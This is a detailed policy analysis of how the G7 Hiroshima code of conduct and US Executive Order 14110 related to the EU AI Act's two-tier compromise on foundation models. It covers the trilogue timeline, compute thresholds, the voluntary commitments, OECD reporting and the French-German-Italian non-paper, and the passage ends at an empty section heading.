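# How the G7 Hiroshima code and US Executive Order 14110 influenced the EU's compromise on foundation models

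## The EU negotiation on foundation models and the outside initiatives of 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. The treatment of foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, was among the hardest points to negotiate. The compromise puts light duties on the providers of all such models and heavier duties on those of the most capable ones.

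Other governments also took action on foundation models while the EU was negotiating. The White House obtained voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from seven AI companies in July 2023 and from eight more in September. On 30 October the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, drawn up in talks known as the Hiroshima process. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, the same day. Two days later the British government opened an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The EU reached its deal about five weeks after the summit opened. It is hard to establish whether these four initiatives changed the deal's content, partly because of how the EU makes its laws.

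### How the negotiation worked

To pass most EU laws, the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member governments, must agree on an identical text. They usually reach that agreement in trilogues, which are closed meetings that also include the Commission. According to *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, the EU treaties do not mention trilogues. They began informally in the early 1990s and became the normal way to legislate. Negotiators held 973 of them in the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term.

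Each side arrives with a mandate. Politicians settle the contested points at trilogues, and staff of the three institutions work through the drafting at technical meetings in between. Parliament and Council also hold separate contacts with each other. The three institutions share a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise text.

Sweden held the rotating presidency of the Council when the talks opened in June 2023. Spain took over in July and spoke for the 27 governments. Because a presidency cannot concede much on its own authority, the Spanish team sent notes to the member states' ambassadors in Brussels, setting out possible compromises and asking how far it could go. Parliament's lead negotiators were two rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill: Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, for the internal market committee,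 and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, for the civil liberties committee. The Commission had written the original bill and supplied compromise drafts when Parliament and the Council were stuck.

Outsiders can see little of the trilogue negotiations. Del Monte quotes an EU court on the "absence of detailed and uniform minutes" of trilogues. The presidency's notes to the ambassadors, which were marked restricted, are therefore among the best dated evidence of what the negotiators were considering. However, they record one side's proposals, not the discussions themselves.

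### Where the Council and Parliament started

The Commission's 2021 bill sorted AI systems by use. It would ban some uses, regulate "high-risk" ones strictly and place few requirements on the rest. A model that can draft a contract, write code and imitate a politician has no single use, and the bill had no rules for it.

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems with many possible uses that someone might build into a high-risk product. The Commission would decide later which requirements applied, and in what form, through an implementing act, which is secondary legislation over which member states keep control. *Regulating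 Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal, attributes the delay to governments' wish to avoid a clash as their disagreement on the subject grew. It also notes that developers could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in their terms.

Parliament had more time to watch ChatGPT spread. Its two lead committees adopted a draft mandate on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, a report by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Parliament's text was the first version of the bill to use the term "foundation model". PYMNTS's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* summarises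 the definition as a model trained on broad data, designed for general outputs and adaptable to a wide range of specific tasks.

Parliament wrote the duties for these models into the law itself, in a new Article 28b that applied equally to small developers and OpenAI. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, providers would have to work with independent experts to find and limit foreseeable harm to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to document their models for the companies building on them. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated, design their models to guard against illegal output, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data.

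### Why a two-tier approach emerged in October

The Council's mandate regulated finished systems based on what people would use them for, while Parliament's regulated the underlying model whatever its use. In a note to the ambassadors on 17 October, ahead of the fourth trilogue, the Spanish presidency proposed a way to combine the two approaches. The note is another Council of the European Union document titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023).

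The presidency reasoned that a company building a product on someone else's model cannot make that product safe or lawful without information about the model, so every provider should document and evaluate its models and share information about them. It also worried that the most capable models, whose abilities were "not yet fully understood", might bring systemic risks, such as danger to life or public health at large and mass disinformation that harms democratic processes. Providers of "very capable" models would therefore also assess and mitigate such risks and submit to external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This gave Parliament the binding duties on models that it wanted while exempting most developers from the heavier ones.

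At this stage, the presidency added a third category to the two tiers, covering general-purpose systems "at scale", with provisional thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, therefore counted three tiers.

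The presidency suggested using training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, to separate very capable models from the rest. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by the time they run gives a rough total. For example, a thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, running for 10^7 seconds (a little under four months), perform 10^25 operations. In October the presidency proposed that a model above a threshold, which it did not specify, should count as very capable unless its provider could show otherwise. It also wanted providers of very capable models to draw up a voluntary code of conduct on handling systemic risk.

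Parliament was moving the same way. On the eve of the trilogue, Tudorache told Fleming-Jones in a Euronews interview, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, that he saw no scenario in which the rules on foundation models would disappear. But he expected "a further refinement" of which models they covered, and said negotiators were working on technical criteria. The approach also had an industrial attraction because, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) observed, the stricter duties would fall mainly on leading providers, most of them from outside Europe.

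### The calendar of 2023

After the trilogue of 24 October, an agreement on tiers looked close, but it broke down on 9 November at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group. According to Taylor Wessing, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models under pressure from their domestic AI companies, and Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early. *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, dates the three governments' joint paper in favour of a code of conduct to 18 November. The Commission responded a day later with a softer text that kept the tiers but replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term used in the Act. A technical meeting on 27 November still ended without progress on the issue, according to the agency's *AI Act, European co-legislators still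 looking for solutions to break deadlock*. On 1 December, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre, still described the Council as divided.

| Date (2023) | EU negotiation | Outside initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Parliament's committees adopt a draft mandate with duties for foundation models | |
| 19–21 May | | G7 leaders meet in Hiroshima and call for joint work on generative AI |
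| 14 June | Parliament adopts its position; first trilogue | |
| 18 July | Second trilogue | |
| 21 July | | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 12 September | | Eight more companies join |
| 2–3 October | Third trilogue | |
| 17 October | Spanish presidency proposes tiers, a compute trigger and a voluntary code | |
| 24 October | Fourth trilogue; agreement on tiers appears close | |
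| 30 October | | G7 publishes its code of conduct |
| 30 October | | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 1–2 November | | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 5 November | Presidency presents a draft text with tiers | |
| 9 November | Talks break down over opposition from France, Germany and Italy | |
| 18 November | The three governments circulate their joint paper | |
| 19 November | Commission presents a compromise text | |
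| 21 November | Negotiators discuss the Commission's text | |
| 27 November | Technical meeting ends without progress on foundation models | |
| 28 November | Presidency sends ambassadors a draft with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP | |
| 6–8 December | Fifth and final trilogue; political agreement on 8 December | |

The numbering of the trilogues follows the Council's; Euronews counted the meeting of 24 October as the fifth.

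The presidency had proposed tiers, a compute trigger and a code of conduct 13 days before the G7 code and the US order came out, so neither published text can have given it those ideas. The three governments revolted ten days after both texts came out, so the texts could have influenced them.

### Who took part in both sets of talks

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The three EU member states in the group, France, Germany and Italy, are the three that rejected binding rules in November. Spain, which had to broker the compromise, is not a member.

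France, Germany and Italy did not necessarily take their preference for voluntary codes from the G7. Two of them had national developers to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. The three are also the EU's largest countries by population. The Council decides on such laws by qualified majority, and a group of at least four states with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block one. The three have nearly half the population and needed only one ally, so any presidency would have had to take their position into account, even without the G7.

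Unlike Parliament's rapporteurs, who had no seat in the G7 talks, the Commission took part in both those talks and every trilogue. Its officials could bring ideas from the G7 into the AI Act and from the draft Act to the G7. In July 2023, when the trilogues had just begun, the Commission was also seeking a "global deal for AI", according to Agence Europe.

### What would count as evidence of influence

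The most direct evidence of influence is a negotiating document that cites an outside text as a model or a reason, but the negotiators left few clear citations of this kind. Under the presidency's draft of 28 November, a second Council of the European Union note from 2023, providers of the most capable models would help to draw up codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The draft came four weeks after the G7 code, so the phrase could plausibly refer to it, but the clause names no instrument. Companies also cited foreign practice. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a lobbying paper from October, called the tiers "out of step with international co-regulatory approaches". The paper shows that this argument was circulating before the G7 published its code, but not that any government accepted it.

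Distinctive wording shared by two texts can be evidence of unacknowledged borrowing. The term "red-teaming" is poor evidence, since AI developers, academics and officials were all using it by 2023. The figure of 10^26 operations, which appears in both Executive Order 14110 and the presidency's draft of 28 November, is better evidence because drafters could have picked many other numbers.

A change of position soon after an event is weaker evidence of influence, and its strength depends on what else happened around the same time. The G7 code could explain why France, Germany and Italy changed position in November, but lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha could explain it at least as well. Distinguishing between the two requires knowing what the three governments wanted before 30 October and what reasons they gave afterwards.

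Participants' testimony is often the only evidence of what influenced them in closed negotiations, but politicians have reasons to present a compromise as their own achievement or as part of an international consensus. Remarks made before the event are at least free of hindsight. Tudorache, Parliament's lead negotiator, already expected to narrow the rules when he gave the interview, a week before the G7 code appeared.

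The order of events is weak evidence of influence by itself, because two texts can resemble each other through a common source. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes a prominent paper of July 2023 that had already given 10^26 as an example of a threshold for dangerous capabilities, and drafters in Washington and Brussels could each have taken the figure from there. The tiers may have come from earlier EU laws. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, puts basic duties on all platforms and extra ones on the very large. The Digital Markets Act, which covers the most powerful technology companies, uses the same figures of 45 million end users and 10,000 business users that the presidency proposed in October. It also lets companies contest their designation, much as the presidency wanted to let model providers do.

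The G7 code, published at the end of October, could still have influenced an EU draft from mid-October, because the Commission and the three G7 governments were already working on the code. The White House commitments had been public since July, so EU drafters could read them that autumn.

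## The voluntary commitments: from the White House list to the G7 code

The Commission was promoting a voluntary code for AI companies before the trilogues began. On 31 May 2023 Margrethe Vestager, its executive vice-president for competition and digital policy, announced one after a meeting in Sweden of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where the two sides coordinate policy. She called generative AI "a complete game-changer" and promised a draft "within the next weeks", according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The Independent reported that the code would bridge the gap until the EU's law took effect, which could take up to three years.

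Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) describes a plan for officials to write non-binding standards on risk audits, transparency and other matters, put them to the G7 leaders as a joint transatlantic proposal, and encourage companies to sign up. Vestager also hoped to bring in Canada, Britain, Japan and India, according to IET's *Voluntary AI ethics code could come within weeks, EU chief says*. The G7 leaders had set up the Hiroshima process less than two weeks earlier. *G7 Leaders Publish AI Code of Conduct* (2023), by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, describes it as in effect a working group on the opportunities and risks of AI.

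For Vestager, then, a voluntary code was a first step and the AI Act a second, and the Commission worked on both at once.

### What companies promised the White House

The US government was the first to publish a list of promises. Brookings' *Regulating general-purpose AI*, an article comparing EU and US policy, lists the seven companies that signed up on 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names the eight that joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. None of the fifteen had its headquarters in the EU.

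The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the eight commitments. The companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts red-team new models. Testers would check in particular whether a model could copy itself, control physical equipment, find and exploit software flaws, or help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They would also test for societal risks such as bias. The companies would tell each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would protect unreleased models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) from hackers and disloyal staff, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses.

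The other commitments were about public trust. The companies would develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. They would also research societal risks and build AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then released. Some commitments involved third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that they lacked details on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and said it would work with allies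 on an international code of conduct.

The White House said it had consulted 20 governments while developing the commitments, including all six other G7 countries. The only EU members on its list were France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. The list did not include the EU itself or Spain, which was then leading the Council's side of the AI Act talks. France, Germany and Italy later rejected binding rules in Brussels, but the White House did not disclose what they had said about the commitments.

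### How the list became a G7 text

On 7 September, seven weeks after the White House announcement, the digital and technology ministers of the G7 (2023) agreed to develop guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Their background document was a report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had compiled in July and August from the G7 working group's input. The ministers also published ten draft principles, which became the first ten actions of the final code after some rewording.

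In their 30 October statement, the G7 leaders (2023) cited the ministers' September statement as the basis for their work. They issued eleven guiding principles and the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which turns each principle into an action and adds detail. Each of the eight White House commitments has a counterpart among the eleven actions.

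| Action in the G7 code | Nearest White House commitment |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and during deployment | 1. Internal and external red-teaming |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | 4. Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | 6. Public reports on capabilities and limitations |
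| 4. Share information and report incidents | 2. Information sharing |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | None |
| 6. Invest in security controls | 3. Protection of unreleased model weights |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | 5. Watermarking and provenance |
| 8. Prioritise research on risks | 7. Research on societal risks |
| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | 8. AI for society's greatest challenges |
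| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | None (commitment 2 includes shared standards) |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | None |

The wording shared by the White House list and the G7 code is much harder to put down to coincidence than the overlap in subjects, since most lists of AI risks in 2023 looked alike. Both texts attach the same caveat to cyber capabilities, that they "could also have useful defensive applications" and so may sometimes belong in a system. In both, developers should run an insider threat programme "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". The G7 code also keeps phrases that make sense only in a signed pledge. It mostly lists things that organisations "should" do, but in places it has "organizations commit", although no organisation had signed it. The White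 House list, which companies did sign, uses "companies commit" throughout.

Inflection AI had signed the White House list, and its *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* similarly supported the code because it built on commitments "like those made at the White House in July" and extended them beyond the US. The Commission's part in the drafting is harder to trace. The ministers' September draft refers to "placing on the market", a defined term in EU product law that also appears in the AI Act. An American drafter would have had little reason to choose it. The requirement for technical documentation and the emphasis on data protection also fit European practice, but other G7 members had privacy laws too, and none of these passages is signed. The transatlantic plan of May is even harder to trace because Vestager described it only in general terms.

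Of the three subjects without a White House counterpart, two were already in the G7 ministers' September draft: risk management policies and technical standards. The ministers had also promised to keep considering the third, copyright and data protection, which became the eleventh action in October. The final text also added incident reporting. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) concluded that the code "builds upon and aligns closely with existing policies across G7 members". In places, though, the American contribution was more direct, because the drafters copied whole clauses.

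### What the eleven actions involve

Testing takes up the most space in the G7 code. Under the code, developers should test their systems at several points, above all before release, in secure environments and with some independent outside testers. They should also keep technical documentation up to date and try to make datasets and design decisions traceable. The code lists more risks than the White House commitments did. The G7 added nuclear weapons, interference with critical infrastructure, models that train other models, disinformation and other threats to democratic values, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or community. It then called on developers to address "in particular systemic risks", a term the Spanish presidency had also used in its note to ambassadors two weeks earlier.

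Under the G7 code, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with what they find. The G7 encouraged them to let users and third parties report problems, for instance through bounty schemes, and to document reported incidents. They should also share information about incidents, security risks and dangerous capabilities with other companies, researchers and public authorities. The code does not set a deadline for reporting an incident, define a serious incident or specify which authority should receive the report.

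Under the G7 code, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should cover the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming, the system's limitations, and its effects on matters such as discrimination and privacy. It should be clear enough for the businesses and people using the system to understand. The G7 also wanted companies to adopt and disclose risk management policies, update them regularly and train their staff to follow them.

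The G7 extended the White House security commitment, which focused on unreleased model weights, to algorithms, servers and datasets, with both physical and digital protection. It also widened the companies' watermarking commitment from sound and images to AI-generated content in general, "where technically feasible". The G7 also encouraged developers to use labels or disclaimers so that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

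Under two of the actions, companies should prioritise research into safety and societal risks, including risks to children, democratic values and the environment, and develop AI for problems such as the climate crisis, health and education. Another action encourages them to help write international technical standards, for example for watermarking and testing.

The last action, on data, is among the weakest. The G7 encouraged developers to manage the quality of their training data to limit bias, and to adopt safeguards for privacy and copyright. Cleary Gottlieb noted that the code does not specify how companies should manage data quality, and that it was unclear how they could comply in practice. Parliament's mandate for the AI Act already contained a more concrete provision, a duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training material.

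### What the code lacked in 2023

The G7 published its code without signatories, writing only that organisations from business, academia, civil society and the public sector "may endorse" it. Companies could welcome the code publicly, as Inflection AI did, but there was no register of who had accepted it. In this respect the code was weaker than the White House list, where the public knew which companies had made the promises.

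There was also no monitoring. The G7 members committed to "develop proposals", with the OECD and others, for tools to help organisations stay accountable. Until then, they encouraged companies to assess themselves. Companies faced no penalty for ignoring the code, and qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where feasible" made it difficult to establish that a company had done so.

The code also had no precise scope. It applies to "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative systems, but Cleary Gottlieb observed that it does not conclusively define the term. Unlike the White House, the G7 named no models as reference points, and it set no threshold for computing power or number of users. This mattered for the EU negotiations because the two-tier approach depended on separating the most capable models from the rest. The code supported giving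 those models special attention, but it contained no legal test that legislators could use to identify them.

These gaps limited the code's effect on companies, though it still had some use as a policy text. According to a Brookings article with a co-author working at the European AI Office, the code would need an enforcement mechanism to change industry practice substantially, either in the code itself or through "a credible link to incoming regulations". The AI Act was the obvious candidate for such a link.

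### How the Commission presented the code

On the day the G7 published the code, the European Commission announced in *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) that the principles and the code would "complement, at international level" the binding rules in the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council had yet to settle. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who had joined the G7 leaders' statement, described the EU as "a regulatory frontrunner", said the code reflected EU values, and called on developers to sign and implement it as soon as possible.

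The Commission was therefore not offering the code as a replacement for the law. It had an interest in this reading because it had proposed the AI Act, but the other voluntary texts of 2023 support it. Vestager had wanted a code to cover the period before the Act applied, and the companies that made the White House commitments had promised to keep them until regulation arrived. The G7 asked organisations to follow its code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

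The G7 deliberately let jurisdictions choose how to apply its principles. In September, its ministers had agreed that jurisdictions could use "legal frameworks", "voluntary commitments", other instruments or a combination, and the final code likewise allows each its own approach. The United States and Japan could therefore accept the code without promising a law like the EU's, and the EU did not have to give up its own. An EU government could also endorse the code and still prefer self-regulation at home, as France, Germany and Italy did within three weeks. Cleary Gottlieb, writing on 1 November, found it unclear how the code would fit with existing and emerging binding rules in the G7 countries.

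### Reporting under the code since 2025

The G7 took more than a year to set up the monitoring it had promised. On 1 December 2023, a week before the EU deal, its ministers endorsed a broader policy framework. The European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) lists the framework's four parts as the analysis of risks, the guiding principles, the code and joint projects. In May 2024 Japan launched a group of 49 supporting countries and regions, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa. By then the G7 had asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

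The result was a questionnaire about how organisations manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that had promised to take part when the questionnaire launched on 7 February 2025. Six of them, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, had signed the White House commitments, and the other seven were Japanese. The OECD published a first batch of 19 reports that spring, and the total for 2025 reached 25, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

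Participants must report every year and attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not "assess or verify the substance", according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses its annual report, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its answers. Removal would damage an organisation's reputation at most, and because the OECD does not check the substance of answers, it would depend largely on others to discover false ones.

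Reviews of the first round of reporting were fairly positive. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed submissions from 20 organisations. In its summary of the results, the OECD (2025) found that many were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help them understand how models behave. Because the organisations chose whether to take part and wrote their own reports, these findings are better evidence of what willing companies disclose than of how the industry behaves. A Brookings review, which drew on the reports, surveys and interviews, judged that the system could be an important advance in international AI governance. It expected the main benefits to come from companies learning from each other's practices and business customers comparing suppliers.

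The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), the new questionnaire is simpler, covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), and has different questions for model developers, application developers and companies that only use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI, the French developer that had lobbied against binding EU rules in 2023. Many of the other organisations that pledged were small firms or users of AI, such as the Paris transport operator RATP. The OECD (2026) described this as extending the system "beyond large model developers". Anthropic and Google, which had reported in 2025, were not on the list of pledges, though organisations can submit a report at any time. The G7 had written the code for developers of the most advanced systems, so wider participation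 does not necessarily mean better coverage of those developers.

Thirty-one organisations submitted reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of them build or use AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying agents' risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach. The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

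By 2026 companies also had to consider how the questionnaire related to the AI Act. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, compared the two in June. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that the Centre found 80 percent of the questions covered topics that are also in the Act or its code of practice. Of those questions, 58 percent aligned strongly or partially with the EU requirements, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. Companies can therefore reuse much of the evidence they prepare for the EU when they fill in the voluntary report.

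## How the G7 code was used to argue for self-regulation

The dispute inside the Council reached Parliament on Friday 10 November, the day after the working group meeting, during a technical trilogue on foundation models and general-purpose systems. Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate, according to the German news service Table.Media (2023). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, was among those who left. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner put the law's chances at 10 percent at most on that Friday and about 50 percent five days later.

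France objected first and then gained the support of Germany and Italy, according to the Brussels news site Euractiv (2023). France and Germany argued that the rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. Eight days after the walkout, the three governments proposed an alternative and cited the G7's principles as a possible basis for it.

### The non-paper of 18 November

Italy, France and Germany set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a short non-paper (an informal document without official status). They welcomed the AI Act in general and accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems, but they opposed "un-tested norms" for the foundation models underlying those systems. Instead, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes "could follow principles defined at the G7 level through the Hiroshima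 process". They could also follow Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged companies to apply the rules for high-risk systems voluntarily to other systems.

The only compulsory element was the model card, a document that describes a model for the people who use it or build on it. Developers would have to write one for each foundation model and make it available. The card would explain how the model works, what it can do and what its limits are, following best practice among developers. The governments' examples were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming to assess security.

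A public body could help write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the body would make suspected violations public. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could introduce them after an observation period and an impact assessment, but only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements without correcting the problem. The three governments also rejected the two-tier approach.

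It was not clear how "mandatory" the self-regulation would be. Under the non-paper, developers "would have to" produce model cards, which suggests a duty for all of them. According to a Reuters report in Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), however, the governments wanted commitments that were voluntary but binding on the providers that signed up. In that case, a developer could avoid the duties by not signing.

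The case for this plan depended on three claims: AI's risks lie in its applications, governments already had an agreed international standard for model developers, and stricter EU rules would burden European companies. The governments stated the first claim openly and warned of "unnecessary administrative burdens", but only implied that the G7 principles were ready to use.

### Do the risks lie in the applications?

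The argument that a law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself was much older than the G7 code. The Commission had designed its 2021 bill around it, and technology companies wanted to keep that approach. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes quoted in *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying. OpenAI had made the same argument shortly before it released ChatGPT. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, defended the non-paper to Reuters in nearly the same words: "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology".

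The German digital industry association Bitkom supported this view by arguing that a model's provider cannot foresee, or fully prevent, the effects of everything that other companies build on it. The same error might be harmless in a video game and dangerous in a hospital, and the company that sells the hospital software knows more about that danger than the model's provider does.

The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, answered with the least-cost avoider principle from the economic analysis of law. It holds that the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For example, if a thousand companies would each have to spend €10,000 to patch a weakness in a model they build on, the developer should fix it if that costs less than €10 million. Hacker argued that without duties on the developer, downstream companies must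 repeatedly correct the same error. Shortly before the deal, Jascha Bareis (2023) similarly argued in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that the three governments' plan would move compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies.

Hacker's argument works for flaws in the model itself, such as poor security or a tendency to give dangerous instructions. It works less well for Bitkom's case, in which the harm depends on how a customer uses a sound model. A law can deal with both by dividing the duties between developers and the companies that build on their models. Some of the non-paper's natural allies also wanted some duties for developers. In a letter of 24 November, the European Round Table for Industry (2023), a forum of 60 chief executives and chairs of large industrial companies, opposed stricter duties for foundation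 models. But it also asked for providers to be "obliged to share the necessary information" about their data, parameters and evaluation tests, because companies downstream would need it to comply with the Act.

The G7 code is also hard to reconcile with the claim that risk lies in applications. *The Illusion of International Consensus* (Schildkraut and Millar, 2024), an analysis by two lawyers at Arnold & Porter, noted that the code applies only to developers of advanced systems and not to the businesses that deploy them. The G7 wanted those developers to look for dangerous capabilities before release, when there may be no application yet. The three governments could still argue that voluntary commitments should cover the technology while laws cover its uses. But they would then be arguing about how binding the rules should be, and would have given up the claim that models carry no risks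 of their own.

### Was there an agreed international standard?

The G7 code was 19 days old when the three governments circulated their paper. It had no signatories, monitoring or precise scope, and the European Commission had announced that the G7 would review and update it as necessary. Schildkraut and Millar described it as relatively high-level principles rather than concrete requirements. The objection that Parliament's duties for foundation models were "un-tested norms" therefore applied to the G7 code too.

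Model cards could more plausibly be called tested, because developers already published them. However, a card based on existing practice might not have required much. In a study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, Stanford University researchers assessed how far foundation model providers met Parliament's proposed requirements and found that the companies "rarely disclose adequate information" about the data, computing power and deployment of their models. The three governments referred to "best practices", so they may have wanted more than the average developer offered, but they left the content of the cards largely to later guidelines.

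The G7 texts did not support the three governments' opposition to tiers either. The G7 addressed its code to developers of the most advanced systems, roughly the group that the Spanish presidency wanted to put in its upper tier. The three governments, all G7 members, wanted the same compulsory card for every foundation model, so on this point the presidency was closer to the code than they were.

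The G7 treated its code as a stopgap rather than an alternative to legislation, and the European Commission called it a complement to the AI Act. The non-paper partly reflects the stopgap idea by proposing to rely on codes "in the meantime". But the three governments did not commit to binding duties afterwards. They left open only the possibility of sanctions for breaking the codes.

### What the model card left out

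The gap between the non-paper and the G7 code is easiest to see when the model card is set beside the code's eleven actions.

| Action in the G7 code | What the compulsory model card would cover |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and during deployment | In part: results of red-teaming and bias studies, but no duty to reduce the risks |
| 2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Nothing |
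| 3. Report publicly on capabilities and limitations | Most of it |
| 4. Share information and report incidents | In part: information for companies that build on the model, but no incident reports |
| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Nothing |
| 6. Invest in security controls | In part: information about security, but no duty to protect the model |
| 7. Help users identify AI-generated content | Nothing |
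| 8. Prioritise research on risks | Nothing |
| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | Nothing |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | Nothing, although the governments separately favoured European standards |
| 11. Manage data quality and protect personal data and intellectual property | In part: results of bias studies, but nothing on privacy or copyright |

The card comes close to matching only one of the eleven actions, the public report on capabilities and limitations. It touches on four more and omits six. Some of the omitted actions, such as building AI for global problems, would be odd legal duties anyway. The more serious omissions concern what a developer does about risk. Under the non-paper, a company that discovered a dangerous capability would have to describe it in the card but could release the model without reducing the danger. It would not have to watch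 for misuse after release, report a serious incident or protect the model from theft.

The codes of conduct might have covered these subjects, since the governments said the codes "could follow" the G7 principles. But that wording did not require the codes to include any particular principle. The codes would also have been optional, and the proposed sanctions would have applied only to breaches of transparency requirements.

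The non-paper proposed stronger oversight than the G7 code, which had no body to check compliance and no prospect of sanctions. Under the non-paper, a body could inspect the model cards, suspected violations could be made public, and sanctions might follow later. Bareis was therefore too harsh in writing that the proposal amounted to lofty principles with "no external check" and no sanctions, but was right that developers would have faced no penalty at the start, apart from damage to their reputations.

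### Would stricter rules burden European developers?

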